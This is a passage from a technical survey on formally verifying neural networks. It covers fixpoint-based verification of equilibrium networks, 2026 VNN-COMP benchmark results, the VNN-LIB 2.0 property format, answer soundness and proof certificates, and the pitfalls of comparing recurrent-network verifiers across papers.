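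*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* avoids the problem by ignoring the intermediate states, since the network's output depends only on the last one. Its tool, CRAFT, repeatedly applies the solver's update to a whole set of states until the new set lies inside the previous one. The new set must then contain all the fixed points, because a solver that started anywhere in it would never leave and would still converge to the fixed point for the given input.

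In the example, suppose the verifier tries the interval $[0,1]$. One update gives $0.5\cdot[0,1]+0.1\cdot[1,2]=[0.1,0.7]$, which lies inside $[0,1]$, so all the fixed points are in $[0.1,0.7]$. Further updates tighten the bounds to $[0.15,0.55]$, then $[0.175,0.475]$, converging to $[0.2,0.4]$. These bounds are also sound, because an update does not move a fixed point, so a set that contains all the fixed points still contains them after the update.

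CRAFT starts from the fixed point for the unperturbed input, which is 0.3 when $x=1.5$. From there, the updates give $[0.25,0.35]$, $[0.225,0.375]$ and so on. These intervals grow towards $[0.2,0.4]$, so none lies inside the one before. CRAFT therefore enlarges the set between updates until an update shrinks it. In tests on a monDEQ with 87 hidden neurons, CRAFT with enlargement enclosed the fixed points for all 100 images and certified 30. Without enlargement, it enclosed them for 50 images and certified 9.

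Intervals are too imprecise for real networks and certified none of the 100 images. Zonotopes are precise, but testing whether one contains another is co-NP-complete, and the number of generators grows with every update. CRAFT regularly replaces the zonotope with a larger one that has as many generators as neurons, plus a box. Checking containment then takes time cubic in the number of neurons. The check can miss a true containment but never reports a false one.

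The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. "Withstood attack" counts the correctly classified images for which an attack found no harmful change, so it is an upper limit on how many images any verifier could prove robust. SemiSDP is an earlier verifier based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Times are averages per correctly classified image.

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Radius | Correct | Withstood attack | CRAFT | Time | SemiSDP | Time |
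|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 0.02 | 99 | 95 | 94 | 8.8 s | 88 | 358 s |
| MNIST | 40 | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 s | 18 | 196 s |
| MNIST | 87 | 0.02 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 2.7 s | 92 | 1,187 s |
| MNIST | 87 | 0.05 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 s | 24 | 600 s |
| MNIST | 648, convolutional | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 s | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 800, convolutional | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 s | | |

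SemiSDP could not handle networks with more than 87 hidden neurons. At the smaller radius, CRAFT proves almost every case that could be true. At a radius of 0.05, it leaves 34 of 70 such cases open on the smaller fully connected network and 45 of 75 on the larger one, but only 12 of 80 on the convolutional network. The paper calls this surprising but does not explain it.

CRAFT also certified larger regions for a monDEQ that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. It divided the input space into small boxes and proved that the network gives a single recommendation throughout each box, for boxes covering 82.8% of the relevant space. The rest included the boundaries between recommendations, where no such proof is possible.

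The proofs concern the exact fixed point, but a real solver stops once its steps become small. In networks such as monDEQs, which have only one fixed point, this gap matters less than in a neural ODE, because any solver that converges will get as close to that point as one likes if it runs long enough. A general equilibrium network may have several fixed points, and the solver and its starting value determine which one the network outputs.

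*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) proposes a continuation framework that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Continuation methods start from an equation with a known solution and track the solution as they gradually change the equation into the one to be solved.

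## What current tools and benchmarks cover

Most of the results so far come from the methods' own developers. The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a more independent measure, because the organisers run every tool on the same queries and hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, according to Kaulen and colleagues. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, with 3,618 queries on 553 networks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, so the competition mostly tests tools on networks they can already read.

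### Solved shares by architecture

The table lists one fully connected benchmark for comparison, then convolutional, residual and attention-based ones. α,β-CROWN won both tracks, and PyRAT came third in both.

| Benchmark | Architecture | Parameters | Queries | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
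| VGGNet16 | convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 83.3% |
| MetaRoom | convolutional | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% | 98% |
| Certified training | convolutional | not given | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% | 55% |
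| ViT | attention | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% | 35% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the smaller traffic-sign networks.

The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already verify, so these percentages don't measure the share of ordinary images that a tool can certify. The certified-training benchmark also overrepresents hard queries. On the full test sets behind it, α,β-CROWN left only 5% of 60,000 queries unsettled within 1,000 seconds each, but 36 of the benchmark's 60 queries came from those that had needed more than 100 seconds or had timed out.

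The two ViT networks have only two and three layers, and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, which makes them easier to bound. The best official result on them came from a tool called ACT, not α,β-CROWN. ACT returned "holds" for all 200 properties, but this result should be treated with caution. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which an attack succeeded, so a wrong "holds" would probably go unnoticed. On CIFAR-100, ACT solved only 24.5% of the queries.

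### Where memory appears in the benchmarks

The network types that Ladner and colleagues list do not include recurrent networks, graph networks or neural ODEs. They list no type for four new benchmarks. Two of these appear from their names to use ACAS Xu networks. The other two use an adaptive cruise controller and a "multimodal" network whose architecture is unclear.

In the benchmark closest to sequence processing, a network predicts how long an aircraft component will last. The network takes a window of sensor readings from several time steps, but it is convolutional and stores nothing between windows. Seven tools solved all 62 of the benchmark's queries.

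The cersyve benchmark includes properties over unlimited time. It tests whether a neural safety certificate satisfies forward invariance, which means that whenever the certificate accepts a system's current state, it also accepts the next one. This is the induction check for an inductive invariant. The benchmark combines the controller, the system's dynamics and the certificate into one feed-forward network, and three tools settled all 12 queries. The systems have at most six state variables, and training had already supplied the candidate invariants. Sasaki and colleagues' competition covers closed loops directly, also with feed-forward controllers.

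### What the tools support

α,β-CROWN's developers list recurrent networks and transformers among the architectures they support. The underlying library, auto_LiRPA, cannot process cycles, so it handles recurrence only by unrolling. It can also bound a graph network whose graph is fixed. PyRAT's developers name recurrent networks and transformers too, without explaining how the tool treats the recurrence.

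NNV comes closest to native support for recurrence. It has a star-set method written for recurrent networks and methods for neural ODEs. Version 3 added support for graph networks. Its developers do not mention attention, and NNV has no result on the ViT benchmark. n2v, a successor written in Python, solved 20 of the benchmark's 200 queries.

CORA's developers list the ReLU, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent activations and emphasise closed loops. They do not mention recurrent or attention layers, and they did not enter CORA in the ViT benchmark. Tumlin and colleagues compared their own method with CORA on graph networks, so CORA can handle those.

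No tool description from the 2026 competition mentions searching for invariants of a hidden state, so "supports recurrent networks" usually means that a tool can analyse a sequence of a chosen length. Marabou can verify recurrent networks through RnnVerify, which uses invariants instead of unrolling, but Marabou did not compete in 2026.

### What the standard formats can express

The competition stores networks in ONNX, a file format that describes a network as a graph of standard operators. ONNX has operators for vanilla recurrent, GRU and LSTM layers, so the format could express a recurrent benchmark, but each verifier has to implement those operators.

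Properties are written in VNN-LIB, whose version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output. Benchmark designers have had to work around its limits by changing the network, so the verified network can differ from the one in use. One team added a skip connection that copies the inputs to the output, because its property compared the two. Another built sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB had no way to write them. A third wanted to verify a database index in which one network selects the next, and trained a single larger network instead.

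Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a successor with a precise grammar and meaning. A query can now name several networks, several copies of one network, and values in hidden layers. Roy and colleagues give no recurrent example, but their grammar allows one. For the one-neuron network $h_t=\max(0,h_{t-1}+x_t)$ with inputs in $[-3,3]$, the following query (without its version line) asks whether the state can reach 7 after two steps:

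```
(declare-network step1
  (declare-input x1 real [1])
  (declare-input h0 real [1])
  (declare-output h1 real [1]))
(declare-network step2
  (equal-to step1)
  (declare-input x2 real [1])
  (declare-input k real [1])
  (declare-output h2 real [1]))
(assert (== h0[0] 0.0))
(assert (== k[0] h1[0]))
(assert (and (>= x1[0] -3.0) (<= x1[0] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= x2[0] -3.0) (<= x2[0] 3.0)))
(assert (>= h2[0] 7.0))
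```

The second copy reads its stored state from `k`, and the second assertion sets `k` equal to the first copy's output. The state is at most 6 after two steps, so the query has no solution.

This unrolls the network in the query instead of in the network file. The `equal-to` line specifies that both copies have the same weights, and Roy and colleagues expect large savings when solvers share bounds between copies. The savings may be smaller for a recurrent network, because a bound from the first copy is valid for the second only if the second copy's inputs stay in the same ranges. Here the stored state is 0 in the first copy but can be as large as 3 in the second.

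The language has no "always", "eventually" or "until" operators, and the user fixes the number of copies when writing the query. For a fixed number of steps, "and" and "or" can replace these operators. For runs of any length, the user has to supply an invariant and submit its checks as separate queries, much as cersyve does.

Every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both versions of the format, and four extended ones used only version 2.0. One of these four involves pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries in that benchmark, 46 of them by proof, so tools can already reason about more than one network at once. Two of the other three benchmarks give little evidence of how well tools can prove properties, because every query in them had a counterexample.

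### How far to trust an answer

Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Rounding can change whether a property holds when the outputs are near its boundary. ONNX has no formal semantics to determine which result is right, and a working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format had not announced a release date by 2026. VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the choice of arithmetic explicit. A query that uses the type `real`, like the one above, lets the solver ignore rounding, and any other query refers to the network's actual number format.

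Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a condition by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. The 2026 competition required a counterexample's input to satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers computed the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If that output missed the bad region by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still earned its points, but the result no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property.

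Verification tools can also have implementation faults. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 10 for ACT, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Agate, a new tool, had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The counts include missing counterexamples, so they do not measure how often a tool declared a false property true. α,β-CROWN's error occurred on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team had proposed, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

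A low count of recorded errors is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. A tool loses points for a false "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer states that its "holds" answers are unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proved properties and recorded only two errors. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no recorded errors. Its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but the scoring cannot establish that the code is sound.

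### Certificates for proofs on a smaller network

Running the network can confirm a counterexample but not a proof. A proof needs a certificate, a record of the argument that a simpler program can verify. Marabou can produce one as a tree of its case splits, but the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and producing it requires switching off some of the solver's optimisations. Merging neurons would make the tree smaller, but a certificate for the merged network proves nothing about the original.

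*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* presents a two-part certificate for verifying a network through a merged version of it. One part proves that the merged network has the required property. The other proves that the merged network includes every behaviour of the original on the allowed inputs, so the original must have the property too. The parts are independent, so any proof-producing verifier can supply the first, and any merging method with its own proof rules can supply the second.

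The paper develops this for Marabou and for Ladner and Althoff's method in CORA, which merges neurons and turns biases into intervals. Marabou requires each bias to be a single number, so the paper replaces each equation with two inequalities, or adds an input that ranges over the interval and feeds into the neuron through a skip connection. For the second part, a checker confirms layer by layer that the remaining weights match those of the original network and that each interval is correct. It does not have to decide which neurons to merge, so it can be simple and use exact arithmetic. To save time, the procedure first looks for a merged network on which the property holds, and only then produces the certificates.

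The paper's numerical example shows why such checks are useful. Three removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, and the other two contribute between 0.3 and 1.1. The output range should be $[-0.25,0.65]$, but the paper prints $[-0.05,0.45]$ and uses it as the bias in the Marabou query. With that bias, the output is always at least 0.25, although the original network outputs 0.2 on an allowed input. The bad region consists of the negative outputs, so the faulty query would yield a proof that doesn't cover all of the original network's behaviour. Comparing the bias with the interval from the merging step exposes the mistake.

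The paper presents preliminary work in progress. It contains proof rules and an algorithm but no experiments, so smaller certificates are expected but not demonstrated. The rules cover feed-forward networks. For a recurrent network, a known invariant would already provide much of a certificate for all sequence lengths, because each of its three checks is a feed-forward query that could have its own certificate. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

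### Comparing recurrent verifiers across papers

Without a shared recurrent benchmark, readers have to compare figures from separate papers, which can be very misleading. Ko and colleagues report an average certified radius of 0.0165 for POPQORN on MNIST, using an LSTM with 32 units and 7 steps. Du and colleagues report 0.0054 for the same tool, dataset, and numbers of units and steps. Du and colleagues perturb only one step, while Ko and colleagues perturb all seven, so on the same network the radius Du and colleagues report should have been at least as large. The two teams must have used different trained networks or settings, and this changed the result by a factor of three. That difference is much larger than the 4% by which Cert-RNN beat POPQORN in the same seven-step test.

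PROVER's results vary between papers. Using single planes on an LSTM with 32 units and 4 steps, Ryou and colleagues certified 89% of images at a radius of 0.01. Lin, Chen and colleagues, who developed DeepPrism, report 45% for PROVER at radii up to 0.012. Some of the drop must come from the larger radius, but the published figures do not separate this effect from differences in training.

Papers also use different norms to limit the input change. Lin and Hong limit the Euclidean length of the change at each step, while several other papers limit the change to each number separately. If a step reads 96 numbers, as when a CIFAR-10 image enters row by row, changing each by up to 0.01 can produce a Euclidean length of $0.01\sqrt{96}\approx0.098$. A certificate for a Euclidean radius of 0.01 therefore covers a much smaller set of inputs than one for a per-number radius of 0.01.

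Sequence length is not a uniform measure either. Seven steps may be seven strips of one image, while Jacoby and colleagues' 20 steps repeat a single input vector with small changes. A proof for 20 such steps does not show that a method handles long sequences better than one that stops at seven. Comparisons are worth relying on only when one team ran several tools on the same trained networks, with the same perturbations and time limits, and even then the team had usually developed one of the tools.
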